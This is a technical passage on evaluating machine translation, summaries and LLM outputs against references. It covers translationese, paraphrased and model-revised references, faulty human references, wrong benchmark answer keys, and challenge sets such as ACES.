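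A stable metric may still be inaccurate. On SummEval's older systems, the metrics correlated weakly with human ratings of individual summaries, and adding references strengthened the correlations. For the LLM summaries on GUMSum, the correlations were weak or absent, and adding references made no difference or lowered them slightly. The four LLMs' average ratings were all between 4.07 and 4.82 out of 5, so there was little difference in quality for any metric to detect.

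### References that read like translations

Translations of one sentence vary less, but they tend to differ from natural writing in the same ways. Translators often keep the word order and structure of the source where a native writer would choose something else. Linguists call the result *translationese*. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) argued in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that references in this style favor systems that imitate it.

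One translation test set includes the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle." The usual German translation follows the English phrase by phrase. A freer version starts with the churches' problems and makes them the cause of the silence. If the reference is the usual translation, a system that produced the freer version would lose most of its matches.

The team took 22 English–German systems from WMT 2019 and asked linguists to paraphrase the official references "as much as possible" without changing the meaning. A first trial without that demand had produced only small changes. With the paraphrased references, BLEU scores for the best systems fell from about 44 to about 15, but BLEU ranked the systems more as humans did. Its Kendall's tau with human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which puts about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the human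 order. For the 2018 systems, tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91. The system that humans rated best in 2019 came sixth among the top seven by BLEU with the official reference and first with the paraphrase. Tau also rose for BERTScore, from 0.78 to 0.82, and for chrF, from 0.74 to 0.78.

The matching phrases suggest why. With the official reference, the best system's most frequent match of four tokens, counting punctuation, was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Paraphrasing the reference removed much of the credit for stock phrases in the expected place, so the remaining credit depended more on content.

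Freitag and colleagues also tested three systems whose quality they expected BLEU to misjudge. The first learned only from existing translations. The second also learned from original German text that another model had translated into English, and the third rewrote its output to sound more natural. Human raters gave them 84.5, 87.8 and 86.1 out of 100. BLEU scored them 39.4, 37.9 and 34.6 against the official reference, ranking first the system that humans rated lowest. Against the paraphrased reference, BLEU scored them 12.5, 12.9 and 12.7, which matches the human ranking, though the scores differ by only tenths of a point.

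The paraphrases produced a better ranking than the official references, even though human raters scored them lower for adequacy (81.8 against 85.3). Their advantage did not come from being more accurate, although the team suspects that raters find free translations harder to judge.

The WMT ratings behind these correlations may be less reliable than they seemed. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared WMT's crowd-worker ratings for 2020 with MQM marks from professional translators and found a low correlation. Many automatic metrics correlated better with the MQM marks than the crowd workers' ratings did. If the 2018 and 2019 ratings had the same weakness, part of the measured gain could be an artefact of those ratings.

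A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence because professional linguists did the rating. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) compared two systems built from the same components. The design of the first was chosen by BLEU with standard references, and the design of the second by BLEU with paraphrased ones. With standard references, the second system scored lower, 39.8 against 45.0. But the linguists gave it 4.72 for quality on a scale from 0 to 6, against 4.27 for the first, and preferred it for fluency in 63.8% of comparisons, against 27.2%. A developer with only the standard references would therefore have chosen the worse system. One of the design choices was whether to combine four models. Combining them raised the standard score but lowered the paraphrased one, perhaps because a combination favours common wording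 that all four models share.

WMT's 2020 metrics task added a human-paraphrased reference to its test. Using a standard reference, BLEU ranked all 14 systems above the human paraphrase.

### More references, or better ones

The obvious remedy is to collect several references. Suppose a second translator of the German sentence had written "On May 3 the application was rejected by the board." A shares seven word pairs with this version, for an F1 of 14/19, or 0.74. If the metric keeps each candidate's best score, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.71. If it averages the two scores, A gets 0.486 and B gets 0.482. Both margins are small, and a false candidate, "On May 3 the application was accepted by the board", would score 0.78 against the second reference. Additional references reduce the penalty on correct paraphrases, but under the best-score rule they can't lower the score of a wrong candidate.

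Results from real tests are mixed. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell found no benefit from giving BLEU several references. The official reference and a second ordinary translation together gave a tau of 0.75, while the second translation alone gave 0.76. Adding paraphrases of both left tau at 0.75, while the paraphrase of the official reference alone gave 0.79. BLEU with several references accepts a phrase that occurs in any of them, so it still rewarded the stock phrases in the ordinary translations.

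Zouhar and Bojar did find a benefit, using English–Czech news sentences and four sets of references. Two sets came from standard translation agencies, one from a better agency, and the fourth and most expensive from academic specialists in translation. Averaged over six metrics, segment-level tau was 0.129 and 0.141 with the standard agencies' sets, 0.154 with the better agency's and 0.147 with the specialists'. Averaging each metric's scores over all four sets raised tau to 0.166. In a larger pool that included corrected versions, the gains continued up to about seven references per sentence.

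The worst set of references seems to have consisted largely of corrected output from one of the competing systems. With that set, the 2020 version of COMET reached 0.172, while a version with no reference reached 0.171, so the references added almost nothing.

Free rewording helped in the German study, but in the Czech one the specialists' free translations did slightly worse than an agency's. The difference probably comes from the unit of comparison. Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems over nearly 2,000 sentences, enough for chance matches to largely cancel out. The main remaining problem is then a bias towards translationese, which paraphrasing reduces. Zouhar and Bojar compared individual sentences, where a reference that shares few phrases with any candidate gives the metric few matches to score. Ranking systems and finding bad sentences may therefore require different references.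 This explanation is a guess, because the Czech dataset is small and the two studies also differ in language and human ratings.

Zouhar and Bojar calculated that a developer who can spend two or three times the price of the cheapest set of references should buy better references for some sentences before buying a second reference for all of them.

### Paraphrases written by machine

Language models have made extra references much cheaper to produce. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu et al., 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reference in ten ways, for example by changing its order, structure or formality. It then scored each candidate against the original reference and all ten rewrites, and kept the best score.

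In one example, a Chinese sentence compares two people's favourite fruits. The reference has "my most loved fruit" where the candidate has "My favorite fruit". Adding three paraphrases of the reference raised the candidate's BLEU from 0.014 to 0.251 and its BERTScore from 0.923 to 0.958. Larger tests showed the same pattern, with smaller gains for metrics that already tolerate rewording. On Chinese–English translations from WMT 2022, BLEU's segment-level tau rose from 0.145 to 0.194 and BERTScore's from 0.316 to 0.342, but COMET's rose only from 0.356 to 0.368.

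Most metrics did worse with the average score than with the best score, and chrF fell to 0.105, below the 0.147 it had with a single reference. A candidate needs to resemble only one good version, but an average penalizes it for differing from the other ten.

Some paraphrases change the meaning, which is a weakness of the method. Another GPT-3.5 model judged that 94.6% preserved it. If the failures were random, about 43% of the sentences would have at least one bad paraphrase among their ten (1 − 0.946¹⁰). One of the ten instructions was to change the tense, which seems likely to alter the meaning of some sentences. Under the best-score rule, a bad paraphrase can only raise candidates' scores, including those of wrong candidates that match it. However, removing the doubtful paraphrases hardly changed the correlations, so they did little harm in this test.

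Earlier paraphrasing systems gave less reliable gains. *ParBLEU*, an entry in WMT's 2020 metrics task, added up to 100 automatic paraphrases per reference, but its improvements were "not systematic". Better models may explain the difference, and Ito and colleagues note more generally that machine-written references are only as useful as the model that writes them. *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses references written entirely by LLMs for open-ended requests. With these references, BLEU agreed with human preferences about as well as strong reward models, which are trained for that purpose. Its agreement improved with more references, especially from stronger models.

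Adding paraphrases of a reference still covers only one version of the content. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared types of reference on story endings, where the events in a good ending can be completely different from those in the reference. ROUGE's rank correlation with human scores was 0.023 with the human reference and 0.015 with ten paraphrases of it.

### References made from the candidate

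RevisEval's solution is to make a new reference for every candidate. A language model receives the task and the candidate, then writes an improved version of the candidate to serve as the reference. On the story endings, this raised ROUGE's correlation to 0.172.

The German sentence shows why this can work. A reviser that reads the source would leave A alone, so A would match its reference and score 1. It would change "accepted" to "rejected" in B. B's reference would then be the same as the original one, and B would score 0.71 for word pairs. Plain overlap now puts the two in the right order by a wide margin, because the score measures how much the reviser changed, and the reviser changes only what it thinks is wrong.

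An LLM judge can use the revised text too. With GPT-4 as both reviser and judge, Zhang and colleagues got these values of Kendall's tau with human ratings:

| Task | No reference | Human reference | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Summarization | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Text from data | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Story endings | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

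For stories, the judge did worse with the human reference than with no reference, presumably because it marked down endings that differed from the reference. For translation, where good answers resemble one another, the human reference kept a slight lead. An independently written reference also led slightly on LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that an answer fails to follow its instructions. The judge was right in 79.9% of cases with an answer that GPT-4 had written independently, 79.0% with a revision, and 72.6% with neither.

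The revised reference may keep the candidate's mistakes. If the reviser overlooked "accepted", B's reference would be identical to B, and B would score 1. The instructions make this easy by telling the reviser to return the original text if it is good enough. The judge's instructions for comparing two answers then describe the revised reference as "a reliable reference answer".

When the same model revises and judges, it makes the reference from the task, the candidate and its own knowledge. The reference therefore also adds no information the judge lacked, so unlike a human reference, it can't lower the error floor described earlier. It can still help the judge use the information it has. GPT-4 reached only 74.9% on LLMBar by majority vote over three judgments without a reference, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain from using one.

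Zhang and colleagues discuss what happens when an error survives revision. To compare two answers, their method picks one at random and has it revised with the other as guidance. Suppose the first answer contains an error and two good parts, and the second contains the same two good parts and a third. If the reviser adds the third part to the first answer but leaves the error in, the resulting reference resembles both answers equally, and they argue that the judge is then no worse off than without a reference. That holds for a metric that only counts matching parts. A judge that would have noticed the error without a reference could be worse off, because the reference it is meant to rely on contains the error. The argument also requires the second answer to supply the missing part. They also found that revising each answer without using the other as guidance favoured the revised answer.

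Their factual tests are mostly more encouraging. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct answer from a pair, revision raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.3% to 64.0%, although its accuracy on coding questions fell from 35.7% to 33.3%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o was correct 69.4% of the time without a reference and 70.9% with a revised one. When it first answered the question independently and used that answer as the reference, its accuracy was only 60.3%. An independent answer from a model that often gets the question wrong is a worse reference than a light revision of an existing response.

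In both tests, though, the reviser saw one right answer and one wrong one, so it could often repair the wrong answer by borrowing from the right one. When a judge grades a single answer, the reviser has no second answer to borrow from. If it then changes nothing, the perfect match means only that it found nothing to correct.

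## References that are themselves wrong

Human references contain mistakes too. At WMT, the professional translators who mark MQM errors in machine translations usually mark the human reference as well, as if it were another system's output, so its errors can be counted. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) gathered these marks for 2022 to 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments had at least one marked error. The reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024.

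| Year and language pair | Reference segments with a marked error | Rank of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–Chinese | 86% | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 87% | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 English–German (two references) | 42% and 48% | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 19% | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 32% | 2nd of 15 |

The percentages of faulty reference segments depend heavily on how the annotators worked. The two language pairs with the highest percentages also had the most errors marked in their machine translations. Three people marked each English–Chinese segment in 2022, which presumably gave them more chances to find errors, and that reference still beat every system. The English–Spanish reference had the lowest percentage of faulty segments but lost to seven systems.

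A reference can score worse than a machine translation without being bad. The English–Spanish reference averaged 0.55 penalty points per segment, or about one minor error in every two segments, while GPT-4 averaged 0.12.

Later results are mixed. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human references were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the 2026 human evaluation, translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average score, although only six of the 16 pairs studied included any human translations. Evaluators can no longer assume that the people who write references translate better than machines, though it is too early to say that machines always translate better.

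Bad references are an old problem. In machine translation, *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, 2023) reported them for some language pairs and proposed building synthetic references from the systems' outputs and their MQM marks. In summarization, the 2018 dataset XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts the rest doesn't repeat, such as a person's first name, so a system can match it fully only by adding something its source doesn't support.

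### References that a program chooses

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built a set of automatically selected references for WMT's 2026 test (*In the Blind*, 2026). It covered 16 language pairs, ten of which had no reference with any human involvement. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, three quality-estimation metrics scored the translations, and a program picked one per document.

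The first selection rule chose 154 translations that appeared to be in the wrong language. Nine were flagged only because the language-identification software misidentified Indonesian as Malay. But of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The quality-estimation metrics had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh, and there was no reference to expose the mistake. Adding a penalty for the wrong language removed all 154.

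Human annotators later scored the final references. The ones the program had taken from GPT-5.5 or Gemini were about as good as the translations from the six strongest systems in the competition. The ones it had taken from smaller open models were 14 to 17 points worse than all six on the 100-point ESA scale. TranslateGemma, one of the smaller models, had the best average score of all seven models on the main QE metric, but the annotators gave its selected translations an average of 54 points, compared with about 80 for those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. A reference-based metric would then give the strongest systems lower scores for differing from a worse translation.

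### What a wrong reference does to a score

Suppose the translator of the German example misread "lehnte ab" and wrote "The board accepted the application on 3 May." Candidate B makes the same mistake, so it now matches the reference exactly and its single-word F1 rises from 0.88 to 1, which is a lenient error. A correct candidate, "The board rejected the application on 3 May", falls from 1 to 0.88, which is a strict error. Candidate A stays at 0.74, because its "turned down" matched nothing in the old reference either.

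Kim and colleagues tested such effects by planting errors in references. They took 705 English segments with human-corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and made faulty versions of the translations in seven ways. If the clean reference were "The Vienna board rejected the application", the faulty versions might look like this:

| Planted error | Faulty reference |
|---|---|
| Minor noise | The Vienna baord rejcted the application. |
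| Source copy | The Vienna board lehnte den Antrag ab. |
| Wrong language | La junta de Viena rechazó la solicitud. |
| Unaligned sentence | The meeting then closed. |
| Content addition | The Vienna board rejected the application. The meeting then closed. |
| Polarity flip | The Vienna board did not reject the application. |
| Entity swap | The Prague board rejected the application. |

The candidate stays the same throughout. Let M(h, r) be the score of candidate h with the clean reference r, and M(h, r̃) its score with the faulty one. Two measures compare them:

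violation rate ν = share of segments where M(h, r̃) > M(h, r)

robustness gap Δ = average of M(h, r) − M(h, r̃)

Kim and colleagues consider a metric robust if ν is close to 0 and Δ is positive. These are the violation rates averaged over the three languages. UniTE and XCOMET are learned metrics, like MetricX.

| Planted error | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
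| Minor noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Source copy | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wrong language | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Unaligned sentence | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Content addition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Polarity flip | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Entity swap | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

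The paper concludes that the newer learned metrics are more robust, but only the entity swaps support this conclusion. Without the entity-swap row, chrF averages 0.01, MetricX-24 0.04 and XCOMET 0.05.

A low violation rate is also an odd goal. chrF had a violation rate of 0.00, and its score for the same candidate fell by 27 points when a neighbouring sentence replaced the reference. But the candidate was no worse, so an ideal metric would have given it the same score. If the candidate is good, a large positive gap is a large strict error.

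The wrong-language results for MetricX-24 can be read as encouraging, although Kim and colleagues count them as a weakness. A Korean translation has the same meaning as a German one, so using one instead of the other as the reference should hardly change the score from a metric that handles both languages. On MetricX-24's 25-point scale, a reference in another language worsened the candidate's score by 0.78 points, while an unrelated sentence in the right language worsened it by 7.11.

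Developers mostly care about which system is better, so the team also ranked nine translation systems with clean and faulty references. Five of the seven planted errors reversed at most two of the 36 system pairs, even where scores fell sharply, because the systems lost similar amounts. Wrong-language references reversed three or four pairs for the learned metrics but at most one for chrF. The chrF result is surprising because a German candidate shares little with a Chinese reference except digits, punctuation and a few names. Entity swaps reversed six to eight pairs for chrF and one to three for MetricX-24.

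### Why the entity-swap result is doubtful

Swapping names in the reference reportedly raised chrF by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 49 points for segments with the fewest names and 33 for those with the most.

The score should have fallen slightly. If the candidate contains "Vienna", changing "Vienna" to "Prague" in the reference removes a match and adds none, except perhaps a few letters that match by chance.

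The other German results allow a rough check. A reference in the wrong language lowered chrF by 52.6 points, so the candidates averaged at least 52.6 with the clean reference. Swapped names raised chrF by 32.8, which implies an average of about 85 or more, though this sum is approximate because only 425 of the 705 German segments contained a name. Independent translations seldom overlap that much. Elsewhere in the same paper, one professional German translation scores between 52 and 60 against another.

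A likely explanation is that the team swapped names in a different translation, one very close to the candidate, and compared the result with the clean reference. The paper's example fits this. The clean reference is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden", and the swapped version is "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden." These are different translations of a sentence about battery life. The second probably began with "Voll aufgeladen" (fully charged), and the name-finding software seems to have mistaken "Voll" for a name and replaced it with "Weber". This would also explain why chrF rose less when there were more names, because each swap would take the text further from the candidate.

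In a side experiment, a language model translated each segment with a clean or faulty reference in its prompt. Adding or removing a negation in the reference changed the model's output about as much as giving it a reference in another language, but swapping names hardly changed it. This also suggests that the faulty references weren't all made from the same clean text. If they had been, the two kinds of error should have had similar effects.

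The paper does not explain the rise or say which system wrote the candidates. If the swaps did start from another text, the entity-swap figures are unreliable for every metric, including the changes in ranking. Metrics may still miss wrong names, but the swaps don't establish that they do. Missing them would matter because name errors made up 3% to 15% of the marked reference errors in the three campaigns that counted them separately, and 87% of the affected segments had only one.

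### Attempts to repair the scores

Kim and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by combining each learned metric with a QE metric built on the same model. Averaging the two could not change the violation rate. The QE score Q is the same with either reference, so it cancels:

[M(h, r) + Q]/2 − [M(h, r̃) + Q]/2 = [M(h, r) − M(h, r̃)]/2

The sign and ν stay the same, but the gap is half as large, so a good candidate loses half as many points to a bad reference. The violation rate doesn't reflect this benefit.

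Taking the lower of the two scores reduced XCOMET's violation rate on entity swaps (the segments with the fewest names) from 0.38 to 0.21, largely by ignoring the reference, since the QE score was the lower one in 55–80% of segments. The difference between the two scores also served as an alarm for bad references. It was evaluated by AUROC, the probability that the alarm ranks a faulty reference above a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The alarm reached 0.85 to 0.88 for copied source text and unaligned sentences, but only 0.52 for entity swaps with XCOMET. The doubts about the data also apply to the entity-swap results, but the alarm seems useful for gross errors and requires only one extra QE run.

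### References with natural errors

Planted errors may differ from real ones, so the team also used the two human references for English–German in 2024. They scored the second reference as a candidate against the first, keeping only the 288 segments where the second had no marked error. The first reference was clean in 73 of these segments and flawed in the other 215.

| Metric | Score, clean reference | Score, flawed reference | Correlation with MQM, clean | Correlation with MQM, flawed |
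|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 59.9 | 52.2 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| XCOMET | 0.961 | 0.910 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| COMETKiwi (QE) | 0.963 | 0.895 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

MetricX-24's correlation fell only from 0.26 to 0.24, while chrF's changed sign. COMETKiwi's scores and correlation also fell, even though it doesn't use the reference, so the segments with flawed references must differ in some other way. They may be harder to translate. That could explain all of XCOMET's decline and some of chrF's, so chrF's change of sign is weaker evidence than it appears that flawed references distort its scores.

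The correlations for the clean group also can't have come from either translation's MQM scores. Both translations in that group have no marked errors, so their MQM scores are zero in every segment, and nothing can correlate with a constant. The paper does not say what produced the figures, so this test adds little to the evidence from the planted errors.

### Wrong answer keys

Answer keys for difficult questions can also be wrong, and strong models have begun to expose the mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, grading them against answers from the experts who contributed the problems. At first OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several. The team went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each time, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's, which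 brought Astra's final score to 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, which requires a rather loose reading of the question.

Checks like this find only the wrong keys that a model disagrees with. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody has a reason to recheck it, so the corrections tend to raise the model's score.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists audited six existing benchmarks. Of the 308 errors classified, 194 were in the benchmark, 95 came from the grader and only 19 were the model's. The benchmark errors include unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys. One question asked for the energy of a quantum system without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

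The corrected scores need careful reading. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after auditors removed 86 faulty questions instead of correcting them, which left 116 of 202. But the auditors had checked only questions on which every one of the model's attempts in an earlier run was marked wrong, so any faulty questions it had "passed" stayed in. If the model had earned nothing on the 86, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82% (0.473 × 202 / 116 = 0.82).

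CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, gives better evidence. Physicists examined all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and removed one. The same judge graded the model before and after these changes, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some of the repairs added missing assumptions to the questions, so wrong answer keys account for only part of the rise.

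Having models vote on the answer key is less expensive than asking experts. A vote can suggest which answers in the key to check, but it is a poor reason to change them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a test on cybersecurity questions. A program flagged questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources. The key was wrong in 24% of cases and right in 65%, so most of the time the models had made the same mistake.

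Wrong answer keys also last a long time. Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that developers rarely revisit a key after release and that later benchmarks copy its errors.

### Why key errors matter more near a perfect score

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, repeats an estimate that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on the benchmark ArabicMMLU to about 96%. This limit hardly mattered while systems were scoring 60%.

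Suppose that 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 keys are wrong, that a system is as accurate on those 40 questions as on the rest, and that it never gives the key's wrong answer.

| Questions the system answers correctly | Score | Marked wrong | Share of these with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 57.6% | 424 | 9% |
| 900 | 86.4% | 136 | 29% |
| 950 | 91.2% | 88 | 45% |
| 975 | 93.6% | 64 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 96.0% | 40 | 100% |

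A developer who improves the system from 950 correct answers to 975 halves its real errors, from 50 to 25. But the number of answers marked wrong falls only from 88 to 64, and most of those 64 are marked wrong because the answer key is wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled*, gives the general formula:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of all keys that are wrong, c is the share of questions with wrong keys that the system appears to fail, and f is the share of all questions it appears to fail. The result, θ, is the share of apparent failures with a wrong key. In the fourth row of the table, θ is 0.04 × 1 / 0.064, or 0.625. As systems improve, f shrinks while π stays the same.

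Guo measured this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to a later relabelling, 11.1% of the labels in its 50,000-image validation set are wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the set, and for 1,892 images none of them gave the ImageNet label. Where the relabelling was conclusive, 61% of these images had a wrong label. By the formula, c is only about 0.2 here, so on roughly four in five of the mislabelled images at least one classifier gave the same wrong label. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet's own training labels, which may contain similar mistakes.

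Researchers often make a new benchmark by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. This keeps items whose reference answers are wrong, along with the hard ones. ImageNet-Hard was made this way, and by the same relabelling, 32% of the images it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

Errors in an answer key don't always change which system comes first. If no system reproduces the errors, every system loses about the same share of its score. Guo rescored models on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images using the corrected labels. The best model's accuracy changed by only one point, which could be chance, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

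The ranking is less reliable if some systems have learned the answer key. Suppose one system correctly answers 950 of the 960 questions with correct keys, and another answers 940. The first matches none of the 40 wrong keys, but the second saw the benchmark during training and matches 20. The second system then scores 96.0%, while the first, which is more accurate, scores 95.0%. Because only 96% of the keys are correct, a system can score above 96% only by getting some questions wrong.

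## Wrong outputs that the reference does not expose

Even when a reference is correct, an evaluator can accept a wrong output, because the error may be on a point the reference doesn't mention or the evaluator may miss an obvious difference between the two. If the reference is faulty, the output may also contain the same fault.

| Lenient error | Reference | Wrong candidate | What exposes the error |
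|---|---|---|---|
| Added claim | The board rejected the application on 3 May. | The board rejected the application on 3 May because of its cost. | The source |
| Changed word | The board rejected the application on 3 May. | The board rejected the application on 8 May. | The source, or a close reading of the reference |
| Shared mistake | The board will eventually reject the application. | The board will eventually reject the application. | The source, or a second reference without the mistake |

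The German source for the last row is "Der Vorstand lehnt den Antrag eventuell ab." *Eventuell* means "possibly", but it looks so much like "eventually" that a hurried translator and a weak system could both get it wrong.

In the first row, the system invented a reason for the rejection that is not in the German. The reference gives no reason either, but this is weak evidence of an error, because the translator might have left one out. The invented reason barely lowers the word overlap. The candidate's single-word F1 is 16/20, or 0.80, still above the 0.74 of the correct candidate A.

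Even checking the answer to a factual question against the source may not reveal a false claim added to it. Suppose the answer to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" is "George Eliot, who was born in 1820." The name matches the reference, but Eliot was born in 1819, and neither the question nor the reference gives the year. FactForm, the grader described earlier, would probably give this answer nearly full marks, because the error isn't about who wrote the book.

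The reference contains everything an evaluator needs to catch a changed word. If the evaluator accepts "8 May", it has compared the texts badly, and a better comparison would correct the error. But no comparison with the reference, however careful, can expose an invented reason or a mistake that the output shares with the reference. Those errors are part of the evaluator's minimum error rate, which only more information can lower.

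### ACES: pairs built to mislead a comparison

*Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 metrics from WMT 2022 and 2023 on such errors. Its test set, ACES, has 36,476 items in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of error, nearly all of them accuracy errors. Each item has a source, a reference, a good translation and a wrong one. A metric passes if it scores the good translation higher.

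In some items, an evaluator can tell which translation is right only by checking the source. German distinguishes a male baker (*Bäcker*) from a female one (*Bäckerin*), but the English word "baker" covers both. If the source has *Bäckerin* and the reference has "baker", the correct translation has "female baker" and the wrong one has "male baker", but the reference fits both equally well. Other items of this type use words with two meanings, such as "since", which can refer to time or to a cause.

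In other items, the reference contains the answer, but its wording is closer to the wrong translation than to the good one. For the hardest number and name items, the researchers made the wrong translation by changing one number or name in the reference itself, while the good translation is a paraphrase with very different wording. These items repeat the comparison between candidates A and B on a large scale.

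The paper uses a form of Kendall's tau that counts ties as wrong, so a result of τ means that the metric is right on (1 + τ)/2 of the items. Converted in this way, some of the 2023 results are:

| Error in the wrong translation | chrF | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi (QE) | MetricX-23 | MetricX-23-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | 82% | 65% | 77% | 49% | 52% |
| Omitted content | 89% | 91% | 96% | 78% | 84% |
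| Mistranslation | 58% | 70% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Too specific ("BMW" for "car") | 15% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Too general ("vehicle" for "car") | 20% | 63% | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Text left untranslated | 89% | 86% | 45% | 74% | 69% |
| Wrong language | 85% | 54% | 35% | 26% | 15% |

chrF does far worse than a coin toss when a single noun is too specific or too general, because the wrong translation is otherwise a copy of the reference. BLEU is worse still, at 8% and 7%.

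Many QE metrics did as well as metrics that use a reference. Moghe and colleagues explain that they built the items to make the reference useless or misleading, so this result doesn't mean that references are useless in general. On items with nonsense words or wrong numbers, names, dates or units, the version of MetricX-23 that uses a reference was right 83% of the time, and the version without one 80%. On a mixed group that includes the "baker" items, the version with a reference was right only 70% of the time, compared with 81% for the version without one. The reference helped a little where it contained the answer, but it seems to have done harm where it was too vague.

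Metrics that use the source can also prefer wrong outputs. COMETKiwi often preferred an untranslated copy of the source to a translation, presumably because a copy has exactly the right meaning. Most learned metrics also preferred a translation into a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Similarly, QE metrics chose fluent Russian over correct Kazakh in WMT's 2026 references. MetricX-23, with or without a reference, performed close to chance when the wrong translation contained added content.

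Moghe and colleagues also tried early LLM judges, which did worse than chrF overall. The best of them, GEMBA-DA, used only seven different scores across the entire set. Many pairs therefore tied, and ties counted as failures, so its result partly reflects how coarse its scores were. These judges are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

*ACES* (2022), the paper that introduced the set, acknowledges other limits: English–German and English–French have the best coverage, errors that are easy to generate by program have more examples, and mistakes in the underlying datasets may have carried over. The test is also easier than real use because it pairs each wrong translation with a good one. A metric can rank the wrong translation lower and still give it a passing score.

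### Checking a summary against its article

References expose even fewer errors when the output is a summary. A reference translation covers its whole source, but a reference summary leaves out most of the article, so most claims it doesn't mention are true. Suppose the article reports that the board rejected the application by five votes to four, and the reference summary is "The board rejected the application on 3 May." One candidate correctly adds "by five votes to four" and another wrongly adds "by six votes to three". ROUGE gives them the same score because none of the added words is in the reference.

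SummEval's human raters scored consistency (whether the article supports the summary's facts) separately from relevance, coherence and fluency. The vote example suggests one reason why ROUGE correlated so weakly with the ratings of individual summaries. To catch invented facts, an evaluator has to check the summary against the article.

A common design works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into short claims: the board rejected the application, it did so on 3 May, and the vote was six to three.
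2. The checker finds the passages of the article that bear on each claim, or takes the whole article if it is short enough.
3. A second model decides whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.
4. A rule combines the verdicts into one result for the summary.

Here the third claim fails. If the score is the share of supported claims, the summary gets 2/3, but a longer summary with nine true claims and the same false one would get 9/10. Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide an error. "The board rejected the application because it was late" might become "The board rejected the application" and "The application was late." Both could be true even if the board rejected the application because of the cost.

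Small error rates on single claims add up over a summary. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and misses 30% of false ones, and its errors are independent. If one rejected claim is enough to fail a summary, 40% of summaries with ten true claims will fail (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 19% of summaries with nine true claims and one false one will pass (0.95⁹ × 0.3). If it takes two rejected claims to fail a summary, only 9% of the correct summaries will fail, but 72% of the summaries with one false claim will pass.

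### How many errors automatic systems find

Scores don't show which errors an evaluator has noticed, so one of WMT's 2025 tasks required systems to mark the wrong passages in each translation. Lavie and colleagues compared these, character by character, with the passages that human annotators had marked. Precision is the share of the system's marked characters that the annotators had also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' marked characters that the system found. A passage marked with the wrong severity earned half credit. Low recall means that the system made many lenient errors.

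The best system on average was GemSpanEval, a Gemma 3 model that Google trained for the task, with an F1 of 13.5% over 16 language pairs. A second set of human annotations reached 47.5% on the 14 pairs that had one.

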